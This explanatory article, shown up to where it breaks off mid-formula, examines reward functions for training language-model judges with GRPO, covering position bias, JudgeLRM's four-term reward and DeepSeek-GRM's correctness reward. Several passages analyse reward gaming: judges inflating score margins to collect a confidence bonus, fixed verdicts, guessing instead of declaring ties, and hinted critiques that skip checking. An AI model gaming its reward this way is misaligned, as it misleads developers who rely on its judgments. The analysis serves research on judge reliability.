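# Reward functions for training language-model judges with reinforcement learning

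## How reinforcement learning trains a language-model judge

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates other models' answers. It reads a question and one or more answers, usually writes out some reasoning, and ends with a verdict, which is either the name of the better answer or a score for each. Developers first made judges by prompting general-purpose models. Since April 2025 they have also trained judges with reinforcement learning. The model writes many judgments, a formula called the reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring judgments more likely. The judge therefore learns to produce whatever the reward function scores highly, which may or may not be careful assessment.

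*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a judge comparing two answers. A short text describes a French pub called The Phoenix, with its price range and location, and the question asks only for its name and type of establishment. Answer A gives both but adds the location and price. Answer B gives only the name and "pub". The judge drafts a checklist, works through it, notes that A includes attributes the question didn't ask for, and picks B. It also faults both answers for writing "pub" where its checklist has "French pub". That criticism is doubtful, but it applies equally to both answers, and the verdict is correct.

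Developers use judges to rank models, to supply the reward when they train other models, and to pick the best of several candidate answers (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *JudgeBench*). Testing or training a judge requires pairs of answers in which the better one is already known. The preference label records which answer is better, and it can come from people, from a stronger model or from a checkable answer. For checkable labels, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions with known solutions several times, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one to make 350 pairs. In 2024 many strong models did little better than guessing on these pairs. By spring 2026 the best of the 21 judges tested in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) agreed with the labels 96% of the time.

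A pairwise judge sees two answers together and picks the better one. A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins. In the pointwise version of J1, a family of judges from Meta, the model sees one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-GRM, another judge from 2025, can read several answers in one prompt but still gives each its own score.

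### Why a rule can supply the reward

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every output, and a trustworthy one is hard to get for open-ended writing. A judge's output is easier to score because, although its reasoning may run to hundreds of words, a pairwise verdict takes one of two values. A few lines of code can compare that verdict with the preference label, even when the original question has no checkable answer. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on both mathematics problems and ordinary chat requests. For each chat request, a model wrote one answer to the real request and another to a deliberately altered version, so the preference label was known before any judge saw the pair.

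The judge's complete output gets a single number as its reward, and every step before the last gets zero. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls this an outcome-level reward. The judge in the pub example would get the same reward with or without its complaint about the missing "French". An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to write example reasoning for the judge to copy.

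Each reward is weak evidence that the judge assessed the answers well, because a guess between two answers is right half the time, whereas a guessed answer to a mathematics problem is nearly always wrong. If the better answer comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer earns half the available reward without assessing anything. Such verdicts are degenerate, as are verdicts that always favor the longer answer.

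### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in the paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict an output's reward. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of a group of outputs as the prediction.

Training on one pair starts with sampling. The judge reads the prompt and writes, say, eight complete outputs, each with its own reasoning and verdict. Each output is a rollout. Suppose the preference label is B, six rollouts end in B and two end in A, and the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout stands above or below its group:

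Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The mean reward here is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. On a harder pair, where only two of eight verdicts are right, the two correct rollouts each get +1.73 and the six wrong ones each get −0.58. Training therefore reinforces successes and penalizes failures more strongly when they are rare.

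Because this formula subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change the advantages. For example, a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. A reward function changes the training signal only if it changes the order of the rollouts or the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards.

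If the judge's verdicts on a pair are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Larger groups make this less common. A judge that is right nine times in ten on some pair will get every verdict right about 66% of the time in a group of four, but only about 19% of the time in a group of sixteen. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because the advantage depends entirely on a rollout's peers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which applied GRPO to a much larger reasoning model, used 16.

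Next comes the update. Training raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it in a rollout with a negative one. All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so a muddled sentence on the way to a correct verdict gets the same encouragement as a sharp one. To keep a single batch from moving the model too far, GRPO tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the model sampled it, and maximises

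min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by a fifth in a correct rollout or fallen by a fifth in a wrong one.

The last component is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If k is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, the penalty for that token is k − ln k − 1, multiplied by a coefficient β. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal. When the current model gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gave it 0.25, k is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.19 before multiplying by β. DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 set it to 0.001 and also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, which loosens the constraint considerably further. GRPO applies the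 penalty in the training objective rather than the reward, so it doesn't affect the advantages. Some later work omits the penalty, including *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which does so for simplicity and to save memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

### Position bias and how to measure it

Pairwise judges are known to sometimes change their verdict when the same two answers are shown in the opposite order. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, define position bias as the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Across 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations, they found that the bias is not due to chance and that its size varies by judge and task. It depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on their length.

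Researchers measure it by judging every pair twice, once in each order, and they report several different numbers:

- Single-order accuracy is the share of correct verdicts in one of the two orders.
- Position-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders.
- Consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer both times, right or wrong.
- The flip rate is the share of pairs in which it picks a different answer after the swap. When every output contains a verdict, consistency and flip rate add up to 100%.

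Four invented judges on the same ten pairs show how far apart these can lie.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Right only with better answer first | Right only with better answer second | Wrong in both | Accuracy, better answer first / second | Position-consistent accuracy | Consistency | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 60% / 60% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 80% / 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
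| R | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 60% / 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| S | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% / 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

P, Q and R each average 60% accuracy over the two orders, so a reward for each correct verdict would give them the same average score if every pair appeared in both orders. A reward given only when both verdicts on a pair are correct would give them 60%, 40% and 20%. Consistency alone doesn't measure correctness, since P is 100% consistent but gets four in ten pairs wrong, and it could do this by always choosing the longer answer. R favours neither position overall because its errors cancel out, but the order of the answers decides eight in ten of its verdicts.

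Average single-order accuracy equals position-consistent accuracy plus half the share of pairs that the judge gets right in exactly one order, so that share can be calculated from the two accuracies.

Papers define "order" differently, and under some definitions a judge with position bias can score about the same in both orders. In the table, one order puts the better answer first in every pair. Other papers take each pair in random order and then swap it, so a bias towards the first position helps on half the pairs and hurts on the other half. Whitehouse and colleagues report such figures for an untrained Llama-3.1-8B on 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. It scored 54.7% in one order and 54.1% in the other, but it judged only 30.2% of the pairs correctly in both orders, and 44.1% of its verdicts changed when the answers were swapped.

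Repeating the same prompt does not expose a judge's position bias. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small open models on 534 JudgeBench pairs with random sampling switched off. Swapping the order of the answers gave flip rates between 31.5% and 50.4%. As a control, they reran 100 pairs in the original order and no verdicts changed, whereas swapping the answers in those pairs changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. Norman and colleagues similarly found that Qwen 3 8B had nearly perfect repeatability but the strongest lean towards one position of all the judges they tested.

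In *Tampered ML* (October 2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues tested whether the strongest models still have this problem, using unusually similar pairs. They took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and had a model insert one methodological flaw into a copy of each, changing a median of 2% of the text. Prompted judges then had to say which of the two designs was sounder. They judged each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time in one order and 25% of the time in both.

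Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, averaged about 66% over single orders but judged only 43% of pairs correctly in both orders. By the identity above, it was right in exactly one order on roughly 46% of pairs. The newer Opus 5 judged 77.9% of pairs correctly in both orders. When a model got only one order right, it was usually the order with the sound design first.

When the judge chose correctly in only one order, it was mostly not by luck. Ebadian and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind these correct choices, and in 92% of Opus 4.6's cases the reasoning identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered. Yet with the designs swapped, the judge argued for the wrong one. This casts doubt on the idea that better reasoning alone will cure position bias.

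Ebadian and colleagues measured this effect on a set where order matters more than usual, because they had removed pairs that a panel of models already solved in both orders. Their human check also suggests that about 14% of the pairs lack a clear flaw. On MT-Bench, an older benchmark of chat answers, Norman and colleagues found almost no overall position bias in the same Opus 4.6, which departed from an even split by 0.4 percentage points. That fits Shi and colleagues' finding about the quality gap, since two chat answers usually differ by much more than 2% of their words.

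The direction of position bias also varies between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that, on article summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 heavily favoured the second answer while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. No fixed correction, such as a bonus for the second answer, could therefore suit every judge.

A pointwise judge sees one answer per prompt, so answer order can't affect its scores, but studies disagree about whether this makes it less accurate than a pairwise judge. Ebadian and colleagues found that every model was less accurate when it scored designs in isolation, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Whitehouse and colleagues found that the untrained Llama-3.1-8B did better pointwise on JudgeBench, where it got 46.3% of pairs right, compared with 32.3% pairwise. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies measured pairwise accuracy. Ebadian and colleagues used single-order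 accuracy, which gives half credit for a verdict that flips when the answers are swapped, while Whitehouse and colleagues used position-consistent accuracy, which gives none. Pointwise judges also produce ties, as Llama-3.1-8B did on 26.9% of the JudgeBench pairs.

### Judge training before April 2025

Checking a judge's verdict against a label is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used this check to filter training data in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. They made pairs by the altered-request method that J1 later reused, sampled 15 judgments per pair, and randomly kept one of those with the correct verdict. If none was correct, they dropped the pair. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct to imitate the kept judgments, sampled new ones from the improved judge, and repeated the cycle five times. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of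 preference pairs, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%.

To reduce position bias, they randomised the order of the answers and used equal numbers of training examples with A and with B as the correct verdict. This stops a judge from learning to favour one letter, but it does little to stop its verdict on an individual pair from changing when the answers are swapped. On another set of pairs, HelpSteer2, average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0% over the five rounds, and position-consistent accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. The share of pairs judged correctly in only one order is twice the gap between these two measures, so it rose from 18.0% to 20.8%.

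EvalPlanner, Saha and colleagues' system from the pub example, came out in January 2025 and also learned from incorrect judgments. For each pair of answers, it sampled five evaluation plans and eight judgments per plan, four with the answers in each order. After a first round of imitation, the researchers matched correct judgments with incorrect ones and trained with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. EvalPlanner scored 93.9 on RewardBench.

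Duplicating the data in both orders was meant to make the judge position-consistent. But each match paired two judgments of the same order, so training never compared the judge's behavior across orders. An 8-billion-parameter version that Whitehouse and colleagues tested on JudgeBench still scored 38.2% in one order and 62.8% in the other.

Both methods train on batches of stored judgments, which resemble the judge's current output less and less as the judge changes. Self-Taught Evaluators refreshed its batch once per round, and EvalPlanner refreshed its batch once, between its two rounds of preference training. GRPO samples new rollouts at every step. DeepSeekMath had tested the benefit of fresh samples on mathematics problems by fine-tuning one model on correct solutions sampled at the start and another on correct solutions sampled throughout training. The two models performed about equally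 well early on, but the second did clearly better later, as one would expect once the model no longer resembles the one that wrote the stored solutions.

The reward came from DeepSeek-R1, also published in January 2025. DeepSeek trained the paper's first model, R1-Zero, on the sum of two equally weighted rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran code against test cases, and the format reward checked that the reasoning was inside the designated tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though the model had no human-written reasoning to imitate.

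This reward can be adapted to a judge by replacing the final answer with the verdict and the known solution with the preference label. If each term is worth 1, a correct verdict in the right tags earns 2, a wrong verdict in the right tags earns 1, and a wrong verdict without the tags earns 0. The format term matters early in training. Once every rollout in a group uses the tags, the term adds the same amount to each reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. Training then reinforces rollouts based only on their verdicts.

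## JudgeLRM, April 2025: rewards built from predicted scores

JudgeLRM is a family of judges with 3 to 14 billion parameters, released in April 2025 and trained with rule-based rewards like those of DeepSeek-R1. Each judge reads a question and two answers, writes out its reasoning, and ends by scoring each answer from 1 to 10. JudgeLRM is a pairwise judge even though it outputs numbers, because the answer with the higher score wins. Two scores carry more information than a letter naming the winner, so besides rewarding the correct choice, training rewards scores that are close to those in the training data and far enough apart.

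The developers turned to reinforcement learning because fine-tuning a judge on example judgments seemed to help least where judging took the most reasoning. They checked this on PandaLM, a set of answer pairs with human preference labels. GPT-4 rated how much reasoning each pair demanded on a scale from 1 to 10, and the developers counted pairs rated 5 or more as needing reasoning. GPT-4's ratings agreed well with the developers' own labels on 100 pairs (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives F1, a measure of agreement with the human preference labels, for three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

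| Type of application | Pairs needing reasoning | Before judge training | Fine-tuned on examples | JudgeLRM-7B | JudgeLRM's lead over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 57.0 | 62.5 | 67.0 | +4.5 |
| Everyday utilities | 24.2% | 57.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 | +4.3 |
| Search | 18.5% | 44.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 | +2.3 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 50.1 | 58.4 | 60.2 | +1.7 |
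| Office software | 6.7% | 59.7 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.0 |

JudgeLRM's lead over the fine-tuned judge shrinks as the share of pairs that need reasoning falls. This pattern could be partly luck, because there are only five categories, with roughly 100 to 200 pairs each. Some of the lead may also come from the order of the output rather than from reinforcement learning. In the published example of its output, the fine-tuned judge gives its scores before explaining them, whereas JudgeLRM reasons first.

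### The four terms of the reward

The reward for a rollout is the sum of four terms. One is a format term, and the other three compare the judge's two scores with a pair of reference scores from GPT-4.

- The format term is 1 if the output has the required structure, with the reasoning and both scores in their tags. A faulty output gets −0.5 or −1, depending on the fault.
- The relation term is 2 if the judge's scores put the answers in the same order as the reference scores, and −1.5 if they don't.
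- The absolute term is 1 if the judge matches the reference scores, 0.6 for a partial match and 0 otherwise.
- The confidence term is 0.2 if the judge's score margin is at least as wide as the reference margin, and 0 if it is narrower.

The relation term is a correctness reward, since it depends only on which answer wins. The absolute and confidence terms are the new part.

Suppose GPT-4 gave the first answer 8 and the second 6, and the judge's output has the right format. For the calculation, suppose also that a partial match means both of the judge's scores are within one point of GPT-4's, and that the judge gets no confidence bonus if it scores the wrong answer higher.

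| Judge's scores | Format | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9, 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7, 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 7, 7 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6, 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Picking the right winner affects the reward far more than anything else. A correctly formatted output gets at least 3.0 if it puts the answers in the right order, however far its scores are from GPT-4's, and at most 0.3 if it doesn't, even under the most generous reading of the two smaller terms.

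An output with the right order can earn more than another whose scores are closer to GPT-4's. The prediction (7, 6) misses GPT-4's scores by one point in total and (9, 5) misses by two, yet (9, 5) earns more because its margin is wide enough. That ranking would reverse if a partial match required one score to be exactly right, because (9, 5) would then earn only 3.2. Under either rule, (9, 6) earns 3.8 and (7, 6) earns 3.6, although each misses a single score by one point.

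### Ties and fixed verdicts

The relation term counts a tie as a wrong verdict whenever GPT-4 preferred one of the answers. In the example, (7, 7) loses the same 3.5 points on this term as a reversal. It earns a slightly higher total reward than (6, 8) only because both of its scores are near GPT-4's.

A judge that can't tell two answers apart therefore does better to guess a winner than to declare a tie, unless GPT-4 is likely to have scored them equally. If GPT-4 had a preference, a random guess averages 0.25 on the relation term, while a tie always gets −1.5. Suppose GPT-4 gave equal scores with probability t and was otherwise equally likely to prefer either answer. A tie then matches the reference with probability t and a guess matches it with probability (1 − t)/2, so declaring a tie is better only if t is above one third. People judged about 10% of PandaLM's pairs to be ties. If GPT-4's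 scores contain ties about as often, a judge trained on this reward has little reason to declare one, and the JudgeLRM paper notes that scoring answers in pairs seldom produces ties.

The reward gives less protection against a judge that always gives the same verdict. If the first answer is better in half the pairs, a judge that always answers (10, 1) receives about 3.2 on those pairs and −0.5 on the rest. Its average of 1.35 is well short of the 4.2 available, but all its rollouts on a pair would receive the same reward, so GRPO would do nothing to change the verdict. The reward can discourage this behavior only while some rollouts still answer differently.

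### The confidence term and exaggerated scores

The confidence term withholds its 0.2 bonus when the judge's margin is narrower than GPT-4's, but never because it is wider. With reference scores of 8 and 6, a margin of 2 earns the same bonus as a margin of 9, the largest the scale allows. A judge that always used the largest margin would collect the bonus on every pair it ordered correctly.

A wide margin also carries no extra penalty when the judge picks the wrong answer, since the relation term subtracts 1.5 whether the scores were (6, 7) or (1, 10). So despite its name, the confidence term doesn't train a judge to match its margins to its actual chance of being right. The reward favors a wider gap whether that chance is 55% or 95%. A rule that rewarded accurate confidence, such as one based on the squared error of a stated probability, would penalize a wrong answer more when the judge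 was more confident.

Only the absolute term restrains exaggeration, and its effect depends on the other rollouts in the group. If the six predictions in the table formed one GRPO group, the mean reward would be 2.4 and the standard deviation about 1.87. The exaggerated prediction (10, 1) would get an advantage of +0.43 because two of the other rollouts didn't get the order right, so training would make it more likely. In a group of only the first four predictions, the mean is 3.7, the standard deviation is 0.36, and (10, 1) gets −1.39. The restraint is therefore strongest on pairs the judge already orders correctly.

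The absolute term affects the update only if some rollouts land near GPT-4's scores. Suppose all eight rollouts on a pair have the right order but none earns any credit from the absolute term. If six have wide margins and two have narrow ones, the rewards are 3.2 and 3.0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the wide rollouts get advantages of +0.58 and the narrow ones get −1.73, the same as for six correct verdicts and two wrong ones under a plain correctness reward. When the other terms are equal across a group, the 0.2 bonus for a wide margin decides the whole update, even though the relation term is worth 3.5.

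A judge can earn more reward by imitating GPT-4's scores than by always giving 10 and 1, even if it seldom comes close to them. Among the pairs it orders correctly, let p be the share on which it matches both scores, q the share on which it gets partial credit, and r the share on which its margin is wide enough for the confidence bonus. The absolute and confidence terms then give it an average of p + 0.6q + 0.2r. Always giving 10 and 1 earns 0.2, plus a little for the rare pairs where GPT-4's scores were nearly as extreme. If the imitating judge never matches exactly and its margin is wide enough half the time, it earns more once it gets partial credit on more than one pair in six. A judge with some grasp of GPT-4's scale therefore shouldn't move to the extremes, though it still gains from exaggerating just enough to get the bonus.

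We can't tell from JudgeLRM's accuracy figures whether this happened, because they count winners and ignore margins. A plot of the judge's scores and score gaps, like the one Whitehouse and colleagues made for J1, would be more informative. In one suggestive example, JudgeLRM-7B compared two sets of study notes on American history, a vague, repetitive paragraph and an accurate list of dates. Towards the end of its reasoning, it called both "somewhat relevant" and in need of more precision. It then gave the paragraph a 2 and the list a 9. It picked the right winner, since all three human annotators preferred the list, whereas the fine-tuned judge had given both answers a 5. But the seven-point gap is hard to reconcile with the closing remarks, and one example isn't enough to establish whether the confidence term produced it.

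Exaggerated scores matter when they become rewards for training another model, though they do no harm if the judge only has to pick winners. Suppose four answers deserve 9, 8, 5 and 3, and an exaggerating judge gives them 10, 10, 1 and 1. GRPO would push the model equally hard towards the first two answers, even though the first is better. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the limiting case, in which the judge gives every output in a group the same score. A reward that combines this score with whether the reasoning leads to successful execution then ranks the outputs by execution success alone.

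Written reasoning may narrow a judge's score distribution even without such a reward. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that when a prompted judge reasons before scoring, its probabilities can concentrate on very few scores, which often worsens its performance. A bonus for wide margins does not restore the lost information about how sure the judge was.

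### Learning GPT-4's scale

No natural fact determines whether an answer deserves a 6 or an 8, so the absolute term rewards a judge for using the scale as GPT-4 used it. A stricter judge that gives 6 and 4 where GPT-4 gave 8 and 6 picks the same winner by the same margin, and it may apply its standard with perfect consistency. In the worked example, it would still earn nothing from the absolute term and total 3.2, no more than the judge that answered 10 and 1.

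Scores from different prompts are comparable only if an 8 means roughly the same thing each time, and matching GPT-4's scoring habits is one way to get a common scale. The absolute term also has an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4's judgments. Fine-tuning treats a score as text to reproduce, so it has no built-in way to account for 7 being closer to 8 than 2 is. Partial credit accounts for this crudely, with one level of reward between a match and a miss. Later reward designs measured the distance between scores more finely.

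The drawback is that the judge also learns from GPT-4's mistakes. One PandaLM pair asks for a solution to x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. One model answered x = 2 and the other x = 0. Both are wrong (4 is a solution), and all three human annotators recorded a tie. GPT-4 was asked only how much reasoning the comparison needed. It called the comparison straightforward and said that x = 2 was correct. If GPT-4 had been scoring the answers, that error could have led it to prefer the first one. A judge that correctly called a tie would then have lost 3.5 points on the relation term.

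GPT-4's scores can also carry position bias. In the swap test that JudgeLRM reports, GPT-4 was consistent on 85.8% of pairs, so for about one pair in seven its preference depended on the order of the answers. If a training label reflects only one order, a judge can earn the full reward on such a pair by favouring the same position as GPT-4.

### What the ablation shows

JudgeLRM tested whether the score-based terms helped by training a version without the absolute and confidence terms and comparing the two models' F1 scores on PandaLM. It also tested adding a length reward to the full function.

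| Reward used in training | F1 on PandaLM |
|---|---|
| All four terms | 75.05 |
| Without the absolute and confidence terms | 70.36 |
| All four terms plus a length reward | 71.34 |

Removing both the absolute and confidence terms lowered performance by 4.69 points. Because the developers removed them together, each term's contribution is unknown. The absolute term could account for the whole gain, while the confidence term, which rewards a wide margin, had no effect or even did slight harm. Two more training runs, each removing only one term, would have separated their effects.

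The gain was smaller on PandaLM with tied pairs excluded. JudgeLRM-7B reached an F1 of 83.47, and the version trained without what the paper calls the judge-score reward, apparently the same two terms, reached 82.44. The gap is 1.03 points instead of 4.69. PandaLM's test set has about a thousand pairs, so the gap is roughly ten verdicts, well within what chance could produce.

The way F1 treats ties probably explains much of the difference. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the pairs with that label it finds. JudgeLRM's figures appear to average this equally over the three verdicts (first answer, second answer and tie), so ties would count for a third of the score although they make up only a tenth of the pairs. On 44 pairs about Gmail, JudgeLRM-7B had an accuracy of 75.0% but an F1 of only 59.5. A 14-point improvement in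 F1 on ties alone would raise the overall F1 by 4.7 points.

So the two extra terms may have mostly helped the judge recognise ties. That would make sense for the absolute term, because a judge that has learned GPT-4's scale is more likely to give two answers equal scores when GPT-4 does. A judge trained on the relation term alone can use any scores that put the answers in the right order. There is little evidence that the extra terms help the judge choose between answers of different quality.

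Training without the judge-score reward produced most of the improvement on untied pairs, raising the Qwen model's score by about 8 points from 74.48. With the reward, JudgeLRM-7B reached 83.47, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (83.38).

The length reward lowered F1 by 3.71 points, which suggests that longer outputs didn't improve the judgments. GRPO may explain why. Once all rollouts on an easy pair have the right order and similar scores, length may be the only thing that distinguishes them. As with the confidence term, dividing by the standard deviation then makes even a small length bonus push the model towards longer outputs as strongly as a large one would.

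### Answer order

None of the four reward terms compares the judge's verdicts on a pair of responses when their order is swapped. The developers still tested JudgeLRM-7B for position bias, using the validation pairs of JudgeLM, an earlier judge fine-tuned on GPT-4's judgments. The table gives the share of pairs with a consistent verdict and the shares where the judge favoured each position.

| Measure | Qwen 7B before judge training | JudgeLRM-7B | JudgeLM, scores before explanation | GPT-4 |
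|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 77.11% | 84.50% | 73.45% | 85.82% |
| Favoured first position | 12.96% | 5.39% | 19.83% | 5.55% |
| Favoured second position | 9.93% | 10.11% | 6.72% | 3.09% |
| Gap between positions | 3.04 | 4.72 | 13.11 | 2.46 |

JudgeLRM-7B changed its verdict on about a third fewer pairs than the Qwen model it started from (15.5% against 22.9%). All of the improvement came from bias towards the first answer, which fell by more than half, while bias towards the second barely changed. The net bias therefore switched sides and grew slightly, from 3.04 points towards the first answer to 4.72 towards the second. The developers describe the result as more balanced, which is true compared with JudgeLM but not with the original Qwen model. GPT-4's figures need some caution because its three shares add up to only 94.5%.

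Better assessment would explain part of the gain in consistency, because a judge that identifies a real difference between two answers should find it in either order. Wider margins could also have contributed. Suppose moving an answer from first to second place lowers its score by one point and raises the other answer's by one. A verdict of 7 to 6 then becomes 6 to 7 and the winner changes, while a verdict of 9 to 5 becomes 8 to 6 and the winner stays the same. A judge with inflated margins would therefore pass more swap tests even if it were just as sensitive to position. Running the swap test on a version trained without the confidence term would show how much the wider margins contributed.

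Consistency also ignores the size of a reversal, so a change from 7–6 to 6–7 counts the same as one from 10–1 to 1–10. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* instead used the squared difference between a judge's two verdicts, which penalises large reversals heavily. By that measure, prompted judges always did better without written reasoning, even when their average absolute difference was larger. So reasoning seems to make extreme reversals more common in prompted judges. If the same is true of JudgeLRM, the 15.5% of its verdicts that changed could include some very confident ones.

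The test also doesn't measure how many of the consistent verdicts were correct, so JudgeLRM's position-consistent accuracy on these pairs could be anywhere up to 84.5%. The consistency figure might not hold for pairs of more similar answers, given what Shi and colleagues found about the quality gap. Outside researchers later tested JudgeLRM on other pairs.

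## DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, April and May 2025: rewarding only the correct verdict

Other developers were already using a much simpler reward than JudgeLRM's four-term one. DeepSeek-GRM also came out in April 2025, and RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Models (RRM) followed in May. All three used a reward with only two values, one for a correct verdict and one for everything else. This reward needs only a preference label, so developers can train on any collection of labelled answers, even if no model has scored them.

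### DeepSeek-GRM's reward

DeepSeek-GRM can read one answer, two answers or several in the same prompt. It first writes principles, meaning criteria suited to the question, then criticises the answers against them, and finally gives each answer a whole-number score, normally from 1 to 10. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, gave each rollout a reward of

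- +1 if there are two or more answers and the best one gets a strictly higher score than every other,
- +1 if there is only one answer and its score equals its label,
- −1 otherwise.

For single answers, DeepSeek-GRM used only questions with checkable solutions and labelled each answer 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. With several answers, the reward depends only on which one the judge scores highest. For example, if B is labelled the best of three answers, the judge must score B above the other two, but the order of those two doesn't matter.

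| Scores for A, B, C | Reward | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 9, 7 | +1 | B is highest |
| 1, 10, 9 | +1 | B is highest, and the order of A and C doesn't matter |
| 5, 6, 5 | +1 | B is highest, and the margin doesn't matter |
| 8, 8, 3 | −1 | B only ties for the top |
| 9, 8, 3 | −1 | A is highest |

Every training example with several answers had exactly one best answer, so a tie at the top is never right. As with JudgeLRM, guessing therefore earns a higher average reward than declaring a tie. With two answers, a guess earns 0 on average, while a tie always earns −1. Testing was more lenient because Liu and colleagues shuffled the answers and picked a top scorer, so a tied best answer still won about half the time.

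Unlike JudgeLRM's confidence term, this reward gives no bonus for a wide margin, so scores of 6 and 5 earn as much as 10 and 1. A judge might still learn to spread its scores out, because scores bunched together tie more often. The reward also doesn't compare the scores with anyone else's, so an 8 from DeepSeek-GRM need not indicate the same quality as an 8 from another rater.

The reward also does not account for position bias. DeepSeek-GRM can have this bias because it reads all the answers in one prompt, even though it scores each one individually. To counter this after training, the developers had the judge score the same answers many times, shuffling them before each attempt, and added up the scores. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 85.2% with one attempt to 88.5% with 32. Shuffling makes each answer benefit from a favoured position about equally often, but it does not remove the judge's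 bias.

The developers first fine-tuned the model on sampled judgments whose scores agreed with the label, then trained it by reinforcement learning with the two-valued reward. Each stage alone improved the model by about the same amount, and combining them added about another point. The average score across four benchmarks was 66.1 with neither stage, 68.8 with fine-tuning alone, 68.7 with reinforcement learning alone, and 69.9 with both.

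### Judges that already know the answer

For some prompts the model seldom produced a correct judgment to imitate. For these, the developers used hinted sampling, in which they named the best answer in the prompt, sampled one judgment, and kept it if it scored that answer highest. Liu and colleagues observed that these judgments sometimes took a shortcut in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. A judge told which solution is right can score it highest without checking the algebra, and the filter couldn't catch this because it used only the scores.

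It is unclear how much harm the shortcuts did. Removing the unhinted judgments lowered the fine-tuned model's average from 68.8 to 67.4. Removing the hinted ones lowered it to 68.0, though the four scores the paper gives for that version average 67.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may explain why the unhinted judgments seemed more valuable. But the two results differ by at most 0.6 points, and the model had three unhinted attempts at each prompt and only one hinted attempt.

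During reinforcement learning, the judge gets no hint and has to find the best answer by itself. The reward still depends on the same kind of check, so a critique that skips the algebra gets +1 whenever its scores are right.

### A KL penalty instead of a format reward

Liu and colleagues dropped DeepSeek-R1's format reward and instead used a larger KL penalty to preserve the format and "avoid severe biases". They tried coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 and found 0.08 the most stable. That coefficient is twice DeepSeekMath's and 80 times DeepSeek-R1's.

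The effect on the format follows from the GRPO formula. Leaving clipping aside, each token that the judge writes gets a push proportional to

A + β(k − 1)

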